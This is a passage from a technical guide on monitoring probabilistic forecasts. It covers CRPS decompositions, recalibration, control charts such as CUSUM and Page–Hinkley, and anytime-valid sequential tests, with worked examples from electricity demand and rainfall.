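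Hersbach's reliability also misses the errors that the PIT misses. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from Candille and Talagrand. The forecast is uniform either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1, with equal probability. The outcomes are concentrated towards −1 in the first case and towards 1 in the second, so the model underreacts in both. The two errors cancel in the PIT, which is exactly uniform, and Hersbach's reliability is zero. Recalibrating each forecast separately would lower the mean CRPS from 0.167 to 0.133. A demand model that forecasts too high on mild evenings and too low on cold ones has the same kind of fault.

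The resolution can also be negative, which makes no sense for a quantity that should measure information. Suppose a two-member ensemble always forecasts −3 and 3, and the outcomes are −1 and 1. The mean CRPS is 1.5 and the uncertainty is 0.5. On average, half of the gap between the members lies above the outcome, as p = ½ requires, so the reliability is zero and the resolution has to be −1. The forecasts are too wide, but the formula attributes all of the CRPS in excess of the uncertainty to resolution.

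Arnold and colleagues change the formula to use the frequency of outcomes below the gap's upper end and to drop the outer stretches. In this example, the modified formula gives a reliability of 1.5 and a resolution of 0.5, which is still odd for a forecast that never varies. However, it does fix a problem with ties. Hersbach assumed that the outcome never equals a member exactly, and Arnold and colleagues warn that a commonly used R function gives problematic results when it does. Rainfall and retail sales are often exactly zero in both the forecast and the outcome, so the modified formula is the better choice for monitoring them.

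### Recalibrating whole distributions

Siegert also objects that Hersbach's formula does not show how to recalibrate the forecasts to reach the potential CRPS. The other versions all include an explicit recalibration step.

To recalibrate forecasts, Candille and Talagrand (2005) replaced each one with the distribution of the outcomes that followed identical forecasts. When no two forecasts are identical, this distribution puts all its probability on the one outcome that occurred. The recalibrated forecasts then have a CRPS of zero, so reliability equals the CRPS of the original forecasts and resolution equals uncertainty. Arnold and colleagues call such a split degenerate. Sorting similar forecasts into bins avoids this, but the result then depends on the bins.

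Another approach uses the fact that the CRPS is an integral of Brier scores over thresholds. At each threshold, a forecast distribution gives one probability, which isotonic regression can recalibrate without bins. This method assumes only that a higher forecast should not lead to a lower recalibrated probability. It sorts the cases by forecast and pools neighbours wherever the event rate falls as the forecast rises. For example, suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happened in the second, fourth and fifth cases. The second and third cases are in the wrong order, so they are pooled, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses isotonic regression to split both the Brier score and log loss for yes-or-no forecasts. Repeating the Brier score split at every threshold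 and integrating the results gives a split of the CRPS. The same can be done with quantiles, since the CRPS is also an integral of quantile losses.

These two versions recalibrate each threshold or quantile separately, so the results may not form a valid distribution. Arnold and colleagues construct a small example in which one recalibrated forecast gives probability 1 to an outcome below 1 but only 0.5 to an outcome below 2.

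Their own proposal recalibrates whole distributions at once by finding the set with the lowest mean CRPS on the observed outcomes, subject to one constraint. If one original forecast gives at least as much probability as another to exceeding every possible value, its recalibrated version must do so too. The original forecasts satisfy this constraint, and so does a set in which every forecast equals the overall distribution of the outcomes. The components can't be negative because the best set can't score worse than either of these.

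The constraint only helps when many pairs of forecasts are comparable. With few comparable pairs, this version approaches the degenerate one. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations are never comparable, because their cumulative curves always cross. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the far tails, at points chosen so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth. For example, a demand forecast with mean 60 GW and standard deviation 1 GW crosses one with mean 62 GW and standard deviation 1.1 GW at 40 GW. This is far below any demand in the record, so the pair is comparable after the cut. In the machine-learning datasets they studied, none of one method's forecast pairs were comparable before the cut, and about 90% or more were comparable after it.

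The method does not extend to log loss for continuous outcomes, because the recalibrated distributions are discrete and so have no density. Arnold and colleagues know of no replacement with similar guarantees. Operators who want to diagnose a change as well as detect it therefore have a good reason to record the CRPS alongside log loss.

### Five answers for the same forecasts

Arnold and colleagues applied all five versions to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble. The mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty 1.21 mm. Each resolution in the table follows from these two numbers and the corresponding reliability.

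| Version | Reliability (mm) | Resolution (mm) | Components never negative | Usable when all forecasts differ | Computing time for n forecasts grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersbach (modified) | 0.08 | 0.54 | No | Yes | n |
| Brier-based | 0.16 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes | n² log n |
| Quantile-based | 0.18 | 0.64 | Yes | Yes | n² log n |
| Isotonic regression on distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | n² |
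| Candille–Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 | Yes | No | n |

All five decompositions are exact, meaning that their components add up to the mean CRPS, but their estimates of miscalibration differ widely. It accounts for 11% of the score by Hersbach's formula and 45% by isotonic regression. Arnold and colleagues prove that the isotonic reliability is never smaller than the Brier-based or quantile-based one and never larger than Candille and Talagrand's. The lower bound makes sense because a forecast can be calibrated at every threshold separately and still be wrong as a whole. Hersbach's figure has no fixed place in this order. It was the lowest for the rain forecasts, but on a dataset of wine ratings it was 0.08, above the isotonic figure of 0.072.

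Part of the isotonic figure for Frankfurt probably comes from overfitting, because the method fits the recalibrated distributions to the same outcomes it scores them on. The absolute size of a reliability component therefore means little by itself. A team should pick one version of the decomposition and one window length, and compare the component only with its own past values or with another model's on the same outcomes.

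The choice of version can depend on how much computation it requires. A year of hourly forecasts has 8,760 cases and about 38 million pairs to compare, which a computer can handle easily. A retailer with a million forecasts a day would have 500 billion pairs for each day. Arnold and colleagues recommend the modified Hersbach formula when there are too many forecasts for the isotonic method.

### Calibration against discrimination in the rain study

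The Frankfurt forecasts come from a larger study of rainfall forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. Arnold and colleagues compared the raw ensemble with several statistical methods for correcting it. They fitted the corrections on data from 2007 to 2014 and scored all the forecasts on 2015 and 2016, using the isotonic version of the split.

The raw ensemble had very good resolution but poor reliability. Every correction improved the mean CRPS considerably. The two methods that issue distributions with a fixed mathematical shape kept more of the resolution but left more miscalibration than the more flexible methods. A new correction step can therefore lower both the reliability component and the resolution component, so the operator should check that the gain in reliability outweighs the loss in resolution.

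The study also covered forecasts from one to five days ahead. The mean CRPS rose with the horizon because resolution fell. The forecasts became less informative about which days would be wet, as one would expect at longer horizons.

Arnold and colleagues plot such results with reliability on one axis and resolution on the other. All forecasts of the same outcomes share the same uncertainty, so parallel lines mark equal mean scores. The plot works well for comparing a deployed model with candidate models, but less well for tracking one model from month to month, because the uncertainty changes and the lines move with it.

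### What known faults do to the components

We can calculate the components exactly for normal distributions. Suppose the outcomes have an overall standard deviation of 1, and a calibrated model forecasts them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast is its standard deviation divided by √π, so the uncertainty is 0.564 and the CRPS is 0.282.

| Situation | Mean CRPS | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
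|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, spread 0.5 | 0.282 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.564 |
| Stated spread halved to 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.023 | 0.282 | 0.564 |
| Predictor lost, calibrated with spread 0.707 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.564 |
| Every scale doubled | 0.564 | 0 | 0.564 | 1.128 |

Halving the stated spread does not change the resolution, because a reader who knew about the fault could double every spread and recover the original forecasts. Losing a predictor worsens the score far more, but does not change the reliability. When every scale doubles, the CRPS, resolution and uncertainty all double, so the ratio of resolution to uncertainty stays at one half. This makes the ratio better to follow than the CRPS for a quantity whose scale changes, such as the sales of a growing shop.

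In practice, difficult periods rarely double everything. The next table splits the CRPS for the situations compared earlier in the demand example, and for a faulty join that attaches each weather reading to the wrong day. All figures are in MW, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Situation | Mean CRPS | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 564 | 0 | 697 | 1,262 |
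| Scatter up to 1,500, spread correct | 846 | 0 | 564 | 1,410 |
| Scatter up to 1,500, spread still 1,000 | 874 | 28 | 564 | 1,410 |
| Scatter down to 700, mean 500 too low | 494 | 99 | 801 | 1,195 |
| Weather readings on the wrong days | 1,959 | 697 | 0 | 1,262 |
| Weather feed lost, model refitted without it | 1,262 | 0 | 0 | 1,262 |

In the calm spring, CRPS improved even though the forecast mean was biased, and the reliability of 99 MW reflects that bias. The faulty join moves exactly 697 MW from resolution to reliability. Resolution before the fault and reliability after it both measure the average gap between the forecasts and the overall distribution of demand, and they are equal because the CRPS divergence is symmetric. By scrambling the readings, the join turns that gap from useful information into pure error.

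The split also detects the problem with the forecast whose biased mean and overly wide spread cancelled out in the realised-minus-expected check. The reliability component of that forecast is 68 MW.

### Recalibrate or refit

If the reliability component rises while the resolution stays the same, the forecasts still rank the situations as well as before, but the stated distributions are wrong in a way that recalibration can fix. A team can fit a shift of the mean and a rescaling of the spread to recent forecasts and outcomes, then apply them to the model's output without changing the model. Siegert uses a method of this kind that makes the corrected mean and variance linear functions of the ensemble's mean and variance. The four fitted coefficients describe the error as well as correct it.

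Recalibration cannot restore lost resolution, because it only transforms the existing forecasts. The remedies are to repair an input, refit the model on newer data or find new predictors. After a scrambled join, for instance, recalibration would lower the CRPS from 1,959 to 1,262 MW, but only fixing the join would bring it back to 564 MW.

However, lower resolution doesn't prove that refitting would help. In the unsettled winter, even the perfect model's resolution fell from 697 to 564 MW. Dividing resolution by uncertainty doesn't fix this, because for a calibrated model that ratio equals the skill score against the historical distribution, and the skill score fell too.

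It is safer to compute the components for the deployed model and a shadow model on the same outcomes, so that the uncertainty is identical for both, and then compare them. If the shadow model has clearly higher resolution, a refit would add information. If the two differ only in reliability, recalibration would probably achieve most of what a refit would. If both lost the same amount of resolution, the period was harder or they share a broken input.

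A team may also want to explain a change in the CRPS in more physical terms. Leutbecher and Haiden describe ECMWF's approach in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*. It approximates the forecasts and outcomes for each location and lead time by a Gaussian distribution, described in part by the mean and variance of the errors. For normal forecasts with a constant bias, the expected CRPS depends only on the bias, the scatter of the errors and the stated spread. An analyst can therefore change these one at a time from last year's values to this year's and see how much each contributes to the change in the CRPS.

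### Small windows

The mean CRPS over a short window is noisy but correct on average. Its components are noisy and also biased, because the recalibration step partly fits the noise.

Before the drift, the rain forecasts had a true reliability of 0.01 and a true resolution of 0.04. In a window with ten forecasts of each kind, the observed rain frequency in each group has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021. This raises the expected reliability by 0.021 to 0.031, about three times the true value. The expected resolution rises to about 0.05, and the expected uncertainty falls slightly, to 0.24. These errors cancel in the total, which stays at 0.22 on average. With 100 forecasts of each kind, the expected reliability is 0.012.

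The bias grows with the number of groups or parameters in the recalibration. Siegert illustrates this with 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The reliability was 0.022 when the forecasts were sorted into five bins of four to eight cases each, and 0.010 with a logistic curve, which has only two parameters. Neither figure is evidence of poor calibration. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and equal to their bin averages, the binned reliability would still have averaged 0.031. Candille and Talagrand's version is the extreme case, with as many groups as forecasts.

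A team that switches from monthly to weekly charts will therefore see both reliability and resolution jump on the same day, although the model hasn't changed. Using windows of equal length keeps the bias roughly constant, so changes over time remain meaningful.

The operator can also measure the bias by drawing an artificial outcome from each forecast in the window and decomposing the scores against these outcomes instead. The forecasts are calibrated for the artificial outcomes by construction, so any reliability term above zero is due to bias and noise. After a few hundred repetitions, the operator knows what range of reliability values to expect from a calibrated model in a window of that size. If errors in neighbouring hours are correlated, independent draws will make that range too narrow.

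Another option is to fit the recalibration on one month and score it on the next. The difference between the original and recalibrated scores estimates how much recalibration would have improved the score. If the difference is negative, Siegert advises using the original forecasts as their own recalibration and recording a reliability of zero.

### Pooling seasons and sites

Resolution measures how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the overall distribution of the outcomes. It therefore includes differences that everybody knows about, which can make a serious failure look small. Suppose that demand averages 20,000 MW less on summer evenings than on winter evenings, and varies within each season as it does in ordinary conditions. Over a year with equal numbers of both, the uncertainty is 5,631 MW. A forecaster who knows only the season has a CRPS of 1,262 MW and a resolution of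 4,369 MW. The model with the weather feed has a resolution of 5,067 MW. Losing the feed would cut the model's resolution by 14% on the annual record but by 100% within a season.

Pooling can hide miscalibration as well. Suppose a model always forecasts a 50% chance of rain at two sites, and it rains on 70% of days at one and 30% at the other. Each site has a reliability of 0.04. Pooling the same number of days from each gives an event rate of 50% and a reliability of zero.

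One remedy is to compute the components separately for each season or site and average them with fixed weights. Another is to replace the overall distribution in the third step of the recipe with a better reference. Siegert did this for forecasts of the average European summer temperature, which had been rising. The ensemble's resolution was 0.079 degrees with the historical distribution as the reference, and 0.043 degrees with a reference that predicted each summer's temperature from the previous summer's. The reliability stayed at 0.0016 degrees because it doesn't depend on the reference.

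The small-sample bias is larger in separate groups because each has fewer forecasts. A retailer who splits the record by product, shop and month may have only a dozen forecasts in each cell and components that are mostly noise. The better reference avoids this because it removes the known differences without dividing the record. However, it does not reveal miscalibration that cancels out between sites, so a few large groups are still worth keeping for the reliability component.

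## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

Scores and their components vary from week to week by chance, so an operator has to decide how large a rise justifies an alarm. Any rule will sometimes produce false alarms and will take time to detect a real change. Statisticians measure how often false alarms occur by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. They measure how slowly a rule responds by the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

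Suppose hourly demand forecasts are correct normal distributions, and an alarm goes off whenever an outcome is more than three standard deviations from the forecast mean. False alarms then occur every 370 hours on average. If the standard deviation of the outcomes doubles, the alarm takes an average of 7.5 hours to go off. Moving the limit to four standard deviations increases the average time between false alarms to about 15,800 hours, nearly two years, but also increases the detection delay to 22 hours. Small faults take much longer to detect. If demand settles half a standard deviation above the forecast mean, the average delay is 155 hours with the first limit and over 4,200 with the second.

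Rules that accumulate evidence over many hours detect small faults sooner, but they must account for how often someone checks the evidence.

### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An analyst who keeps testing at that level indefinitely as data accumulate is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated a calibration test that accumulates data from the day of deployment. Testing ten times at the 5% level, with an alarm at the first rejection, gave a false-alarm rate of 0.21. Ten independent tests would have given 0.40, but successive tests share most of their data. Testing at 0.5% each time lowered the rate to 0.030.

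The problem gets worse when a team also checks many groups. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 40 patient profiles whose true risk lay exactly on a decision boundary. With ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excluded the boundary was 18.9% at a single look and 76.2% over 20.

Dividing the 5% error allowance among the looks is safe but too conservative, because it ignores the overlap between them. If the monitoring has no planned end, this approach also needs a schedule that sets the allowance for each look. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules on simulated yes-or-no data. One halved the allowance at every look, and its intervals stopped shrinking as data accumulated. The other made the allowance inversely proportional to the square of the number of looks. It worked better, but a bound designed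 for continuous monitoring was tighter still.

Running several charts at once raises the false-alarm rate in the same way. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) gives an example with 12 simulated measurements, each with an alarm threshold set so that two healthy series caused no false alarm. On new healthy data, the individual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and at least one of the 12 went off 98.5% of the time. Two series were far too few to set the thresholds. A retailer with one chart per product has the same problem with many more charts.

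### Rolling means, weighted means and CUSUM

Classical control charts, which come from factory quality control, work best on a score whose average stays constant while the forecasts are right. One such score is the realised log loss minus its expected value, ½(z² − 1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71 for correct normal forecasts.

The simplest chart is a rolling mean. Over 24 hours its standard deviation is 0.144, so a limit at three standard deviations is 0.43. Because the excess is skewed, a correct model's rolling mean exceeds this limit about 0.6% of the time, nearly five times as often as it would under a normal distribution. If the scatter doubles, the average excess rises to 1.5 and the expected rolling mean passes the limit after 7 hours. If the scatter grows by only 10%, the average excess rises to 0.105 and the expected rolling mean stays below the limit. Detecting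 this smaller fault requires a longer window. A 30-day window has a limit of 0.08, which the expected rolling mean would reach after about 540 hours.

An exponentially weighted mean updates a single stored number,

M(t) = (1 − λ) M(t − 1) + λ X(t),

where X is the new score and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.08 it has the same standard deviation as the 24-hour mean. It passes the same limit about 4 hours after the scatter doubles, because recent hours count for more.

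The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has no window. It adds up how far each score lies above a reference level K, starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit H:

U(t) = max(0, U(t − 1) + X(t) − K).

The table follows twelve hours of demand forecasts, with K = 0.42 and H = 9.21. The scatter doubles after hour 4.

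| Hour | Error z | Excess log loss X | CUSUM U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 1.96 |
| 6 | −1.8 | 1.12 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 0.6 | −0.32 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.42 | 4.92 |
| 9 | −2.2 | 1.92 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 6.22 |
| 11 | −2.6 | 2.88 | 8.68 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 9.76 |

The alarm comes at hour 12, after eight hours of bad forecasts. No single error exceeded 2.8 standard deviations, so the three-standard-deviation rule would not have raised an alarm.

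The two constants come from comparing the log loss of the issued forecast with that of a forecast with the same mean and twice the spread. The first minus the second equals 0.75(X − 0.42). The CUSUM is therefore a running total of the differences between the issued forecast and one that is right if the scatter has doubled. Its value is the largest such total over all possible starting hours, so the chart is equivalent to starting a new test every hour and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 theorem by Lorden that if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever rejecting wrongly, the average run length is at least 1/δ. Here a total of 0.75 × 9.21 = 6.9 nats corresponds to δ = 1/1,000, so false alarms come at least 1,000 hours apart on average. The guarantee is conservative, and a team can usually lower the limit after simulating the chart on correct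 forecasts.

With this limit, the average delay after the scatter doubles is about 11 hours, and each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds only about 3 hours. A pair of CUSUMs on the errors themselves, one for each direction, takes about 80 hours to detect a bias of half a standard deviation with a guaranteed run length of 15,800. The four-standard-deviation limit on single errors takes over 4,200 hours to detect the same bias.

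### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

Software for data streams usually calls its alarms "drift detectors", and some of them are control charts. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that the popular Page–Hinkley test is mathematically the same as a CUSUM. In this test, quality engineers compare each observation with a fixed target or a mean estimated from a stable period, while drift-detection software usually compares it with the average of all observations so far, including the current one.

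If 100 good hours precede 50 bad ones, the running average has absorbed a third of the rise by the end, and the chart measures only the remaining two thirds. Franck and colleagues also found little discussion of the process's variation in the drift-detection literature. The limit has to depend on that variation, so a fixed default would be meaningless for a score measured in megawatts.

ADWIN (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) adjusts the length of its window to the data. It keeps recent observations, compares the means of the older and newer parts for many possible splits, and drops the older part when the difference is too large. The window therefore grows while the scores are stable, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks quickly after a jump. According to *When Your Model Stops Working*, ADWIN limits the false-alarm probability within one window but not over the whole stream,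 because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

### A CUSUM for calibration

Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM for yes-or-no forecasts, which needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The analyst first chooses a form of miscalibration worth catching, using two numbers. A shift δ multiplies the odds of every forecast, and a scale γ stretches or compresses the log-odds. A forecast p becomes

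g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 2 and γ = 1, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.33. The chart adds ln(0.33/0.2) = 0.51 if the event happens and ln(0.67/0.8) = −0.18 if it doesn't. Each increment is again the log loss of the issued forecast minus that of the distorted one.

The forecasts vary from case to case, so the chart's limit has to vary too. At each step, the computer simulates thousands of outcomes from the forecasts, updates a simulated chart with each one, and sets the limit at a high quantile of the results. It carries forward only the simulated charts that have not raised an alarm, which keeps the false-alarm probability constant from step to step.

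With a false-alarm probability of 0.5% per step, the chart should run for 200 steps on average before a false alarm. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the average was between 205 and 234. When the true odds were double or half the stated ones, or the log-odds scale was wrong by a factor of two, the chart took 28 to 43 steps on average to raise an alarm with one outcome per step, and 16 to 20 with three.

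The paper also tested the chart on a neural network that separates pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. The researchers left birds and planes out of both training and recalibration, then introduced them at picture 3,501. The chart raised no false alarm before that and went off at picture 3,533.

The simulations used charts designed for the fault that occurred. In the picture experiment, the one-sided charts for underestimated odds and overconfident forecasts raised alarms, but the two for the opposite faults did not. An operator who doesn't know which fault to expect would have to run all four charts, with a stricter limit on each.

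### Evidence that stays valid at every look

Anytime-valid methods, whose error rates hold however often the data are checked, rest on a betting argument. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that the model is fine, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. Under that hypothesis, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 (Ville, 1939). Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore gives a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%, without a preset schedule of checks. Statisticians call this capital process an e-process, and the factor by which a single bet multiplies the capital an e-value.

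Log loss gives the simplest example. Let p(y) be the probability or density that the model gave to the outcome, and r(y) the value from a reference forecast issued at the same time. After each outcome, the capital changes by a factor of r(y)/p(y). If the model's forecast is the true distribution, the expected factor is Σ p(y) × r(y)/p(y) = Σ r(y) = 1, so the bet is fair. The logarithm of the capital is the model's total log loss minus the reference's. The operator can therefore raise an alarm when the model's total log loss exceeds the reference's by ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

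The hypothesis here is that every forecast is exactly right. No real model satisfies this, so a reference that exploits an old, harmless flaw would eventually set off the alarm. The methods below test weaker hypotheses that are closer to what an operator wants to know.

A confidence sequence is the interval version of the same idea. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so an operator can act on any of them at any time.

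### Has the expected score risen by more than a tolerance?

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the hypothesis that the model's expected loss in use is no higher than its expected loss on data from the original conditions, plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The procedure is short:

1. Score the model on held-out data from the original conditions and compute an upper bound on its expected loss.
2. As outcomes arrive, update a lower bound on the expected loss in use, taken from a confidence sequence.
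3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Each bound gets half of the total allowed probability of error. In their simulations, 1,000 held-out cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. For example, with a tolerance of 5 points and an original error rate of 15%, the alarm would go off only once the data showed the new rate was above about 22.5%. Using a larger held-out sample or bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses reduces this margin.

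The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but the losses must be bounded. The simplest version also assumes that the new cases are independent with a constant expected loss. A second version, for conditions that keep drifting, tests the running average of the expected loss. It needs a different bound, which is wider in small samples.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to read clean handwritten digits, then corrupted the images in several ways and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye. In another experiment, a classifier issued sets of labels designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The researchers added three levels of fog to the pictures,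 and only the densest consistently set off the alarm.

They also ran a method that detects any departure from independent and identically distributed data. It responded similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. When the data had shifted before monitoring began, it detected nothing, because the shifted data were identically distributed.

### Is another forecaster better?

An operator who monitors paired differences from a reference has to decide what "better" means over time.

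Choe and Ramdas test the "weak null" hypothesis that, at every point in time, one forecaster has been no better than the other on average so far. Their confidence sequence for the average difference in expected scores assumes only that the score differences are bounded, so outcomes can depend on each other and follow seasons or trends. At each step, the observed difference minus its expected value, given everything known beforehand, has mean zero. The running total of these deviations is therefore a martingale, and the interval's width adapts to their observed variance.

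Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test the strong null hypothesis that one forecaster of yes-or-no events is at least as good as another on every occasion, given the information available at the time. They found that common tests at the 5% level rejected up to 15% of the time when analysts could stop early. They propose instead an e-value computed from the difference in score.

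Suppose the deployed model gives a 0.7 chance of rain every day and a rival gives 0.5. The two have the same expected Brier score if the true chance is 0.6. A bettor who trusts the rival multiplies their capital by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 on a wet day and by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 on a dry one. If the true chance is 0.7, the average daily factor is 0.96 and the capital tends to shrink. If the true chance is 0.5, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.020 a day, and the capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about 147 days.

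Rejecting the strong null shows only that the rival was better at some time. Choe and Ramdas give an example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, which might mislead a reader into switching to that forecaster. The weak null suits a choice between two unrelated models, while the strong null makes sense for comparing a new method with an established benchmark that it must, at a minimum, sometimes beat. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that their e-values have lower power than fixed-sample tests, but both led to the same conclusions in their case study on rainfall forecasts.

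### Monitoring with three stored numbers

Henzinger and colleagues turned the confidence sequence into a program that stores only the number of observations, the average score and a running sum of squared deviations. After each outcome, it gives an interval for the average expected score so far. An update took about 0.2 milliseconds for forecasts over 10 possible outcomes and 0.26 milliseconds for a million. The method requires a bounded score and a true distribution that the forecast does not affect.

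The half-width of the interval after t observations is

[√(2.13Ng + 1.76b²g²) + 1.33bg] / t,

where N is the sum of squared deviations, b is the range of the score, and g is a slowly growing term that pays for the unlimited looks. The table applies the formula to Brier scores, with a 95% level, for a model that correctly forecasts a 0.7 chance every time.

| Observations | Half-width, valid at every look | Half-width, valid at one planned look |
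|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0036 |

The average Brier score here is 0.21, so the interval gives very little information after 100 observations. It is four times as wide as the ordinary interval at first and 2.4 times as wide later.

A second version compares the model with a reference. In one test, the model gave slightly noisy probabilities for a simulated die. The monitor needed 63 observations on average to show that the model beat a reference that treated all states as equally likely. It needed 120 against a reference that took into account which states were possible, and 540 against a reference halfway between that one and the true probabilities.

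### Watching the PIT for any change

*When Your Model Stops Working* introduces PITMonitor, which tracks PIT values instead of scores. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That distribution does not have to be uniform, so a model that has always been miscalibrated in the same way does not set off an alarm. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* tests the stricter hypothesis that the values are uniform.

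For each new outcome, the program finds the rank of its PIT value among all the values so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The program keeps a histogram of these numbers and bets that the next one will fall where earlier ones were common. The payoff e(t) is the histogram's density at the new number, which averages 1 if nothing has changed. Nobody knows when a change might begin, so the capital M combines bets starting at every possible time:

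M(t) = e(t) × [M(t − 1) + 1/(t(t + 1))].

The alarm goes off when M reaches 20, which keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability below 5%.

The experiment used a neural network that predicted normal distributions for a synthetic stream, with 2,500 stable cases before the change. It compared PITMonitor with detectors that tracked the model's errors, all at the default settings of a software library. Each scenario had 10,000 runs.

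| Detector | False alarms | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change in part of the input range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

HDDM_A and DDM watch a stream of right-or-wrong results, so here a prediction counted as wrong if its error exceeded the median training error. HDDM_A found the last kind of change in only 52.5% of runs, and DDM in only 22%. Page–Hinkley gave a false alarm in 99.6% of runs, more because of its default limit than because of the method. ADWIN was the fastest and had the fewest false alarms, but its false-alarm rate comes from 2,500 stable cases and is not guaranteed beyond them. PITMonitor found the change in every run in which it had not already given a false alarm.

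PITMonitor becomes less sensitive as the stable period grows. The bet that starts at case 2,501 has an initial capital of about one six-millionth, so it alone would have to grow 125 million-fold to reach 20. A long history also slows the histogram's response to new patterns, and after a change the ranks gradually return to uniform as new values accumulate. A change that comes after years of stability may never cause an alarm. The paper suggests resetting the histogram periodically or using fewer bins.

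### Why several methods exclude raw log loss

Suppose a loss is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the other. The average is 1, but a sample of 100 cases will contain nothing but zeros 90% of the time. Without a limit on how large a loss can be, no sample of small losses puts an upper bound on the average. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore require bounded losses, and so do the main methods of Choe and Ramdas and of Henzinger and colleagues. This requirement allows the Brier score but excludes log loss, which has no upper limit.

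The CRPS is bounded only if the outcomes and forecasts are. French demand might plausibly lie between 30,000 and 100,000 MW, which limits the CRPS to 70,000 MW. The scores have a standard deviation of only about 400 MW, but the interval formula above also depends on their range. After 1,000 independent hours, it gives a half-width of about 1,390 MW around an average of 564 MW. Capping the score at 10,000 MW reduces the half-width to 210 MW, compared with 25 MW for the ordinary interval.

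For operators who prefer log loss, Choe and Ramdas mention crude clipping, which keeps their interval valid but makes the score improper, and a rescaled difference due to Winkler for yes-or-no forecasts. Operators can also issue a mixture of the forecast and a broad reference distribution, which works for categories. If a yes-or-no forecast is mixed with 1% of a 50:50 forecast, its log loss never exceeds 5.3. The e-values of Henzi and Ziegel work with log loss directly, because the difference in loss between two known forecasts of one yes-or-no event can take only two values. The capital built from r(y)/p(y) also needs no bound on the loss, since it tests the model's exact distribution without estimating an average.

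### Dependent scores, outliers and late changes

Most of these guarantees assume something about how scores relate over time. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring hours cut a test statistic from 3.6 to 1.2, and it has a similar effect on a chart of weekly means. A limit set at three standard deviations by assuming independent scores is really at about one, so a correct model exceeds it about 16% of the time instead of 0.13%. PITMonitor's guarantee also depends on independence, and its paper warns that an unstable data stream may inflate the false-alarm rate.

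Day-ahead forecasts add a complication because the operator issues all 24 hourly forecasts before seeing any outcomes. An unexpected cold front can spoil all of them at once, and betting on the hours one after another would count that single surprise 24 times. The simplest remedy is to average the 24 scores and treat each day as one observation. This gives the chart fewer observations but loses little information if the hourly scores mostly move together.

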